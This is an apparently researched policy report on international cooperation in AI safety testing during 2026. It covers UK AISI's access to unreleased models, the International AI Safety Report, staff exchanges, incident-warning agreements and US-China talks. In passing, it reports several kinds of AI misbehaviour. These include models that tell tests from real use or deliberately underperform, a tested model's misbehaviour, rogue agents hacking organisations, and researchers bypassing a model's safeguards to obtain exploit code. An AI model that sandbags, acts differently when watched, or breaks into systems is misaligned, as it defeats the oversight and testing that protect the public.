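Governments can share methods like these without anyone's permission, but testing an unreleased model depends on the willingness of the developer and its home government. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. This was closer cooperation than anything in the Network's exercises.

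Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how valuable early access can be. The company announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and reports that it was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

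This gave other governments advance notice from a body independent of Anthropic and the US government, but it also left them relying on access that nobody had guaranteed.

### The dispute over access in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos had fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

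Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department informed one company by letter that it needed a licence to give foreigners, including its own staff, access to the named models.

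Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply with the US order blocking foreign access, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. It made no exception for allies. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, notes that the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

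The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight because older and weaker models could do the same things. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, but it also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

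The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had to find and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and a supply of compute. Britain got no comparable promise, so the settlement improved the position of American testers but not of foreign ones.

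Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations. US organisations again had priority on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access but gave access to comparable American organisations. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

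Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, the company said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. British officials feared a protectionist turn among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But the Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week. At that point, the exclusion could have been one company's decision about one model.

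That reading became much less likely on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

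A senior US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This appears to conflict with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had already finished with that model. Foreign governments could not find out what the policy was until a company refused them access.

### Was the security argument a good one?

The American case is that a model that can find weaknesses in software will also find them in American hospitals, banks and power grids. If US agencies test it first, they can repair the weaknesses before anyone else finds them. Officials also feared that China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models, and the director of the CIA compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons.

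Theft is also a danger. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said in October that the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But he was talking about the companies' own security, which keeping British testers out does not improve. Testers who use a model through an interface to the company's servers never hold the file that a thief would want. They do learn what the model can do, and perhaps which systems it can break into.

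A short American head start would solve most of that problem. Britain could accept a known delay of two weeks far more easily than an indefinite one, provided it still had time to test before the launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written about the June order, argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and so leaves the United States less prepared for a crisis that crosses borders. The argument is stronger because UK AISI has a larger staff and budget than CAISI, and Americans also benefit if British testers find a flaw that CAISI has missed.

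### How Britain responded

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the administration. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. According to the newspaper, as cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), UK AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), called the change a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

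Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the report of the request to the report of its reversal. UK AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September, and counting from that date gives 40 days.

Lobbying worked, but it gave Britain no new right to the models. Narayan also planned to warn the AI companies in a speech that they could not be left to regulate themselves, and to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Those rules apply to operators of critical infrastructure, so they would not require AI developers to submit anything for testing.

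The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing mandatory because an institute that relies on voluntary participation "has no teeth". Such a law in Britain might stop a company from skipping tests for its own convenience. It would help much less against an American export order, because the company could not obey both governments and would probably keep the model out of Britain.

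A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee could set how long the American head start lasts and require notice before any suspension. Washington could still break it, but doing so would mean breaking a promise to an ally, whereas it can now withdraw access with almost no consequences. Other proposals would reduce dependence on American models, for instance by having middle powers pool their resources to build their own frontier models.

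Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, doubts that Britain's position can last. He called any national AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than another two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal is evidence against the strongest version of his view, since an administration determined to keep its models to itself would not have given way so quickly. But access was interrupted twice in four months, so it is hard to call it dependable.

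### What UK AISI could still do

UK AISI continued working in September. It could still test any open-weight model and any model already on sale, including those launched on 22 September. It could also keep studying models it had received earlier, and in October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which analyses how Mythos 5 misbehaved in the institute's tests. It could also develop new tests and coordinate the Network, which was Britain's job in 2026.

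When an institute loses early access to a model on general sale, its findings come after the launch, and other governments lose their advance warning. The loss is greater for a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched only for American organisations. An institute outside the United States could not test it even after the launch without special access. If developers release more of their most dangerous models this way, institutes without such access will be unable to test the models that worry governments most.

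The usual measures of survival would not have shown this. Throughout those weeks, UK AISI had its full budget and staff and published steadily, and Britain and the United States both remained members of the Network.

### New governments and new names

Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them. Labour came to power in Britain in July 2024 and gave UK AISI its present name in February 2025. The change of name came with a firmer focus on crime and national security, and ministers said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its core work continued, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on model evaluations dating back to November 2023, before the change of government.

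The American institute changed more. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mandate to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. Yet it kept testing models before release. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had been working with the government on such tests for nearly two years, which means the work began under Biden and continued under Trump.

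New governments in both countries therefore kept the testing but changed its stated purpose. The testing seems to have survived because it served national security, since ministers who cared little for "AI safety" still wanted to know whether a model could break into their networks. Governments are also less willing to share results that bear on national security. As CAISI's work became more valuable to the White House over this period, everyone else had less access to it.

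Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, after winning the midterm elections of November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

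Congress could raise CAISI's budget and write its duties into a statute, so that a later commerce secretary could not change them by announcement. It could also require CAISI to resume publishing its findings. Congressional committees can demand documents without the president's consent, so they may be able to find out what the policy on foreign testers is and who decides it.

Guaranteeing British access would be harder. The June order was a letter from the Commerce Department, and the September restriction was only a request from a White House office. Congress could limit such powers by law, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The new majority also might not want to limit them, because Democrats who worry about AI-assisted hacking may also prefer that American agencies see the models first.

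## Joint reports, staff exchanges and incident warnings among partners

Some forms of cooperation don't require access to unreleased models. Governments can commission a joint review of the science, lend one another staff, or warn one another when an AI system causes harm.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support such a report, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it.

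The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Bengio, as Chair, chooses the writers, sets the scope and makes the final decisions on content and wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides, so a government cannot remove a sentence it dislikes, but members who still object may record their view in a footnote or an appendix. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's role in the second edition as "technical feedback only".

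Britain provides most of the report's support. The rules require no payment from other governments, and the British government owns the copyright. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people at UK AISI and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Most of the writers work at universities, think tanks and other research organisations. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. The rules grant the scientists this independence, but the report still relies on Britain to supply much of its staff. Britain will continue to do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

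The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, with a panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, and by the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Trump administration did not pull out at once. The UK government's panel list of July 2025 still included an American, a Commerce Department lawyer who had replaced the Biden administration's nominee.

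American officials also commented on drafts of the second edition, but when it appeared in February 2026, the United States had declined to back it. The other 29 countries, including China, all continued their support. The US government gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were just avoiding international commitments.

Losing the United States did little damage to the report itself. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. Two interim updates had also come out since the first edition. All this was possible because the report relies mainly on public research, whereas a testing institute needs something that a company or its government can withhold. The report easily passes the existence and output tests. It does worse on the membership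 test because of the loss, which also leaves US officials freer to dismiss its findings.

A yearly report also ages quickly. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results from its o3 model. Bengio had to add a note explaining that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test he had thought was out of reach. The 2026 edition cited gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a sign of recent progress. In November, Nichols (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that AI systems had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in recent months.

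The report's findings about methods should last longer. It warns, for example, that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. A government with no testing institute can learn this from the report and be more skeptical of a company's reassuring test results.

### The climate panel and line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, influenced the rules of the AI report, but the British government did not copy the IPCC's most distinctive procedure.

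Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's long reports, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

This gives the summary unusual authority. In climate talks, a negotiator can hardly dispute a sentence that colleagues from the same government have approved. But delegates can also remove material they find awkward. In 2014 they removed several figures from the summary on cutting emissions because the figures showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. The information stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

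Line-by-line approval is also slow. A full set of IPCC reports takes five to seven years, although much of that time goes into writing and review. That pace is tolerable for climate science, where the main findings change gradually, but an AI report produced that slowly would describe models that nobody uses any more.

The IPCC's central budget is small for an organisation of its influence, at roughly ten million Swiss francs a year, all from voluntary contributions. It covers a small secretariat, meetings and travel for authors from developing countries. The IPCC does not pay its authors, though a few governments fund support units that help the scientists organise their work. The IPCC therefore combines a small pooled fund with a much larger amount of donated labour, and the American retreat affected the two differently.

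The central fund had already lost its US contribution in 2017, when the first Trump administration stopped paying. European governments gave more to cover the gap. A few million francs is a small sum for a group of rich countries, so losing one donor need not be serious if the others care about the work.

The loss of staff was more awkward, because the working group on cutting emissions had to find new support at the start of a cycle that would last years. In February 2025 the American delegation stayed away from a planning meeting in Hangzhou, China. NASA also ended the contract for the group's support unit, and NASA's chief scientist, who co-led the group, did not attend the meeting.

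American scientists continued to take part in the IPCC. Governments usually nominate authors, but the IPCC also accepts nominations from organisations with observer status. A group of American universities with that status set up an alliance to nominate scientists when their government would not. In August 2025 the IPCC chose 664 experts from 111 countries, including Americans, for its next main reports. The withdrawal order of January 2026 could end official participation and stop federal scientists from attending, but it could not stop professors at private universities, who have to find their own travel funding.

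The delegates in Hangzhou agreed on outlines for the three main reports but not on when to publish them, and they failed again to agree on a schedule in Lima in October 2025. The United States had little to do with this dispute. European countries and small island states wanted the reports in time for a review of climate action in 2028. India and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that resisted this, partly on the grounds that developing countries needed more time to contribute. Under a consensus rule, a member that stays and objects can delay the work more than one that leaves.

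No participating government can delay the AI report by objecting, but a British government that lost interest could remove most of its secretariat. Canada or another partner could probably replace those fourteen people quite cheaply with some warning.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between the two procedures, in which an advisory council could change the wording of a UN report on AI if two-thirds of its members agreed to each amendment. No single country could then block a sentence. The aim was to win political support, but a large enough bloc could still remove a correct finding that it disliked.

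### The UN's own panel

The UN did not adopt that proposal. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Common Dreams reports was first suggested by a UN advisory board in 2024. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Secretary-General António Guterres picked them from over 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly then voted on the list. Through that vote, governments have a say in who sits on the panel, but they do not approve its text.

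In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the objection had no practical effect, and two American academics joined the panel. The panel's first report was ready for a meeting of all 193 UN members in Geneva in the summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

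| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the authors** | The Chair | The Secretary-General, with a vote in the General Assembly | An elected group of scientists, from nominations |
| **What governments may change** | Nothing, but they can comment and record dissent | Nothing in the text | Any line of the summary, by consensus |
| **Main support** | Britain, with help from Mila | The UN | Voluntary contributions and unpaid authors |
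| **US position** | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members | Ordered withdrawal in January 2026 |

All three were able to continue without American support because scientists can join as individuals and because they draw mostly on published research. This is weak evidence about whether joint work on classified or commercial information would also continue.

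The two AI bodies overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and, as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* notes, co-chairs the UN panel. The 2026 report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. A merger would end the report's dependence on Britain, and British officials have said that discussions at the UN could inform the choice of a permanent home. But governments would then vote on who writes the report, and the United States rejects the UN's role in AI. The Network, to which the United States still belongs, is another possible home, but its members might want a say over the text.

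### What a person can pass on

Reports work well for sharing written findings, but much of the skill in testing AI models is harder to record. An experienced tester notices that an agent failed because a simulated computer was broken, or that a model is deliberately underperforming, but may struggle to explain how they could tell.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar difficulty in the 1970s. A Canadian defence laboratory had invented a new kind of laser and published how it worked, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins found that every team that got a laser working had been in contact with people who had already built one. AI tests are easier to copy than lasers because an institute can send the code, but the code does not include the judgement needed to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

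Staff on loan also learn what the host has tried and abandoned, which reports rarely mention, and whom to call in an emergency. They take this knowledge home when the loan ends, and the host cannot retract it.

A staff exchange can keep much of its value after it ends, as Britain's part in the American atomic bomb project shows. About two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, then led the design of Britain's own bomb, which Britain tested in 1952.

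Another member of the British team, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. A country that accepts a foreign official has to either trust the vetting by that official's government or repeat it, and repeating it is slow and intrusive.

Unlike nuclear weapons, which were a secret state project, most AI knowledge is held by companies that hire from all over the world. Vetting is still a problem when a test draws on classified knowledge of weapons or intelligence methods. A visitor without clearance can help with published tests but cannot take part in the ones that matter most to national security. Governments also commonly forbid partners to pass on intelligence without permission. A Canadian working at UK AISI might therefore need American consent to see some material, and British consent to report it to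 Ottawa.

Britain and Canada are better placed than most to solve this. Both belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand that already has secure channels and long experience of exchanging staff. The Cabinet Office said the two governments would use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" in the partnership they renewed in October 2026. Only four of the Network's ten members are in the Five Eyes, so France, Japan, Singapore and the others would need separate arrangements. Relying on channels that include the United States could also become a weakness if Washington restricts what its allies may share about American models.

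Even these two countries have moved slowly. They first signed a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, and almost two and a half years later they were still only "exploring" staff exchanges. That suggests few testers, if any, have moved between the two institutes under the partnership. The countries did agree to set up regular exchanges of information about models, risks and testing methods.

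The partners have come closest to sharing staff in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, where UK AISI and Mila have worked together on both editions. Five members of the 2025 team were still there in 2026, three in Britain and two in Quebec. The secretariat's staff handle drafts and comments, not classified tests.

Britain made a similar agreement with Norway on 12 November. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers "committed to explore" six areas, which include closer work between UK AISI and AI Norway on testing but not staff exchanges. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and all the work it describes depends on available resources. On cybersecurity, the two countries would work through their national cyber agencies, which already handle secret material and may be able to start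 sooner than a new exchange scheme could.

A shortage of staff may be as big an obstacle to exchanges as secrecy. An institute with a handful of good testers loses much of its capacity when it lends one for a year, and the borrower may be a richer institute that needs the help less. Short visits for a particular test would take testers away for less time and could still pass on some practical skill. They would also suit a field where testers' knowledge quickly goes out of date.

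### How a warning would have to travel

A report can take a year, and a secondment can take several months to arrange, but an incident warning may be useful for only a few hours. Nichols notes that rogue AI agents have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. If an agent from one company gets into a hospital's network, other hospitals and governments need to know quickly how it got in.

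Someone first has to notice the incident, usually the company that runs the model or the organisation that was harmed. They have to recognise it as serious, send the details to the right people and leave out anything that would help an attacker. The recipients then need the authority to act. A warning can fail at any of these steps, and shared definitions help with only some of them.

The nuclear industry has a binding system for incident warnings. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders. The comparison with AI fails because AI incidents can be harder to detect from outside. A state that hides a nuclear accident risks being found out when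 the radiation reaches other countries, whereas an AI agent that misbehaves inside a company's own servers may leave no trace that an outsider can see.

AI has no equivalent convention, but governments made two political statements on the subject in autumn 2026. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It calls for mandatory testing of models before deployment, "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and efforts to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

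The leaders called on companies, governments and the UN to act but took on no specific duties themselves. The launch list included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

### The Paris Declaration

The second statement is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which President Macron's guests agreed to on 9 November. Both companies and governments signed it, which matters for warnings because the companies will often learn of an incident first.

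The first version of the declaration, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want quick results. Neither government explains the changes.

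The wording varies a good deal in strength from one subject to the next.

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-sensitive test findings** | They "agree to publish" them in a standard format | Commitment |
| **Shared public repository** | They agree to create it, and it "could" hold testing tools, risk assessments and results | Commitment, with the contents left open |
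| **Shutdown mechanisms** | Developers commit to implement them for models within their control | Commitment |
| **Independent evaluation** | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Qualified commitment |
| **Channels for whistleblowers** | Policymakers commit to offer secure ones | Commitment |
| **Timely alerts and common incident categories** | They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements | Shared aim |
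| **A new cooperation mechanism for alerts** | They see value in exploring whether it would help | Only to be explored |

The signatories say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the text does not require anyone to report a specific kind of incident to a specific recipient by a deadline. They also call rapid alert systems "essential" without agreeing to build one. The text is a diplomatic statement with no penalty for ignoring it.

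The repository is the most concrete new promise. It could save a small institute from writing tests that another has already written, and results in one format would be much easier to compare. The signatories set no deadline or budget for it and named no host. It will hold only findings that are safe to publish, so the signatories would need another way to share a newly discovered method of making a model help with a weapon. Anyone will be able to use the repository, including countries and companies that contribute nothing.

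The text on testing is weaker than the September Call, in which leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment. In November, the developers promised to support evaluation where appropriate. Five of the six governments on the first Paris list had also launched the Call. They may have accepted softer language to get the companies to sign, though no account of the negotiations confirms this. That could be worthwhile, because a warning system that includes OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful than a stronger text that no developer has accepted.

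Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The arrangement therefore lacks Google, one of the three leading American developers, and the Chinese government, which is the most likely to hear first about an incident at a Chinese company.

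American companies that have signed could keep sharing some information even if their government lost interest. OpenAI, for example, could warn a French agency about a dangerous flaw without waiting for the US government to join an agreement. The company might hesitate if the warning could lead to a lawsuit or an order to withdraw a product. American officials could also ask to be told first, as they did in September with new models.

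A whistleblower channel gives governments a second source when a company does not report an incident. It depends on employees trusting the promised protection from retaliation. Many of the employees who would see a serious incident at OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States, where none of the governments that made the promise can protect their jobs.

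## What rival states can share: the United States and China

The United States and China did not join the Paris Declaration, but they had already agreed to set up a bilateral AI incident channel. Each is the other's main competitor in AI, so each has to judge whether sharing a piece of knowledge will improve its own safety more than it strengthens its rival.

### When a safety finding also helps a rival

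Relative gains matter most when the same discovery makes a model both safer and more capable, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also made the systems much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that was not.

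Suppose an American laboratory discovers the next such method. If Chinese developers adopt it, their models are less likely to cause an accident that reaches the United States, but they also become better competitors. On a simple account, the United States gains from sharing the method if

S > w × (G − G₀)

where S is the value to Americans of safer Chinese models, G is the capability that Chinese developers gain if they receive the method, and G₀ is what they would have gained anyway. The weight w expresses how much the American government minds a gain by its rival.

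Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 6 and G is 10. If Chinese developers would never have found the method on their own, G₀ is 0 and sharing makes sense only if w is below 0.6. If they could have worked most of it out from published papers, G₀ might be 7. Sharing then adds only 3 to their capability and makes sense for any w below 2, so a government could weigh a Chinese gain almost twice as heavily as an equal benefit of its own and still have reason to share.

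G₀ is high for published research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that American and Chinese AI researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. G₀ is much lower for methods that companies keep to themselves.

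### Which research is safer to share

Bucknall and colleagues published that paper in April 2025. Its main contribution is a framework for deciding what rivals can safely work on together, which sets out four risks. Joint research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or it may help the rival in particular. It may expose sensitive information, such as details of weapons or power grids. It may also give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

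They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and its weaknesses | Less challenging |
| **Protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend the standard to suit their own companies | Less challenging |
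| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster | A partner may use it for harmful work | More challenging |
| **Evaluations** | A joint test of a model's hacking ability | The methods may improve the rival's models | More challenging |

Verification mostly confirms claims that a party has already made, and protocols mostly record common knowledge. Neither has to produce new capabilities. Computing clusters, however, are useful for almost any purpose, and an evaluation can reveal something the rival did not know.

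Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident carries little of any of the four risks. American and Chinese officials could agree that an incident includes any case in which an AI agent enters a computer system without its operator's permission. This would not teach either side how to build a better agent, or require either to describe a real network or give the other access to one. The remaining danger is political, since each government may want a definition that covers the other's typical accidents but not its own.

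A joint test of hacking ability is much riskier for rivals. Testers look for ways to draw out as much of a model's ability as they can. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. Sharing a new technique of this kind could help a rival improve its models. A realistic test would also require details of the systems that an attacker might target, and a hard set of problems would give the rival's developers a score to aim for. Rivals could more safely test whether models produce false or biased content, or work together on the statistics of testing.

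The framework rests on its authors' judgement, and they deliberately left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. It therefore identifies the least dangerous work, which may not be the most valuable. For example, a shared definition of an incident protects nobody until a government reports one. The favourable judgement on verification applies to research on verification methods; sending inspectors into a rival's data centres would be far more intrusive.

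### China's place outside the Network

The Network writes shared testing methods, the sort of work that the framework describes as suitable for rivals. But China is not a member, although it attended the Bletchley Park summit and has supported both editions of the International AI Safety Report.

When the Network started in November 2024, China had no single body that corresponded to an AI security institute. That obstacle to its participation became smaller in February 2025, when a group of Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country abroad. The political obstacle is larger, because CAISI says it uses its place in the Network to counter authoritarian influence.

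China can still read the Network's published manual, but it misses the joint exercises and the working contacts that come with them. The Network's members also don't get to learn what Chinese testers know about Chinese models.

The two governments also prefer different forums. China favours bodies open to every state, such as the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States prefers small groups of partners and direct deals, and voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. Brookings saw a widening divide between the two in the AI summits of summer 2026. On 19 November, Trump spoke against global AI rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). With no shared forum for this work,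 the two governments have to arrange it directly.

### The talks of 2026

The Biden administration held an AI dialogue with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. More sessions were supposed to follow Geneva, but none took place for two years. The change of US president cannot fully explain the gap, because Biden had eight months left in office after the Geneva meeting.

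Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The newsletter AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. But only Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written when Washington had not yet issued a matching statement, took this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready.

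On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the charge groundless. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and announced that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

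Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments confirmed that they would set up the channel. In China's account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and meet again in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

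| Subject | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| **A regular dialogue on AI** | Agreed, with a first session in September and another due in November |
| **A direct channel for AI incidents** | Agreed, but with no published threshold, staffing or procedure |
| **Human involvement in major military decisions** | Agreed in November, according to Bessent |
| **Exchanging good practice on testing models before release** | An American expectation that China's public summary did not mention |
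| **Limits on what either side may build** | Proposed by outside experts, with no sign of agreement |

Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later the governments had not announced a date for the November session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

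Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, which goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also covers chips and trade but not the incident channel. The governments have agreed to create that channel but have not yet shown that it works.

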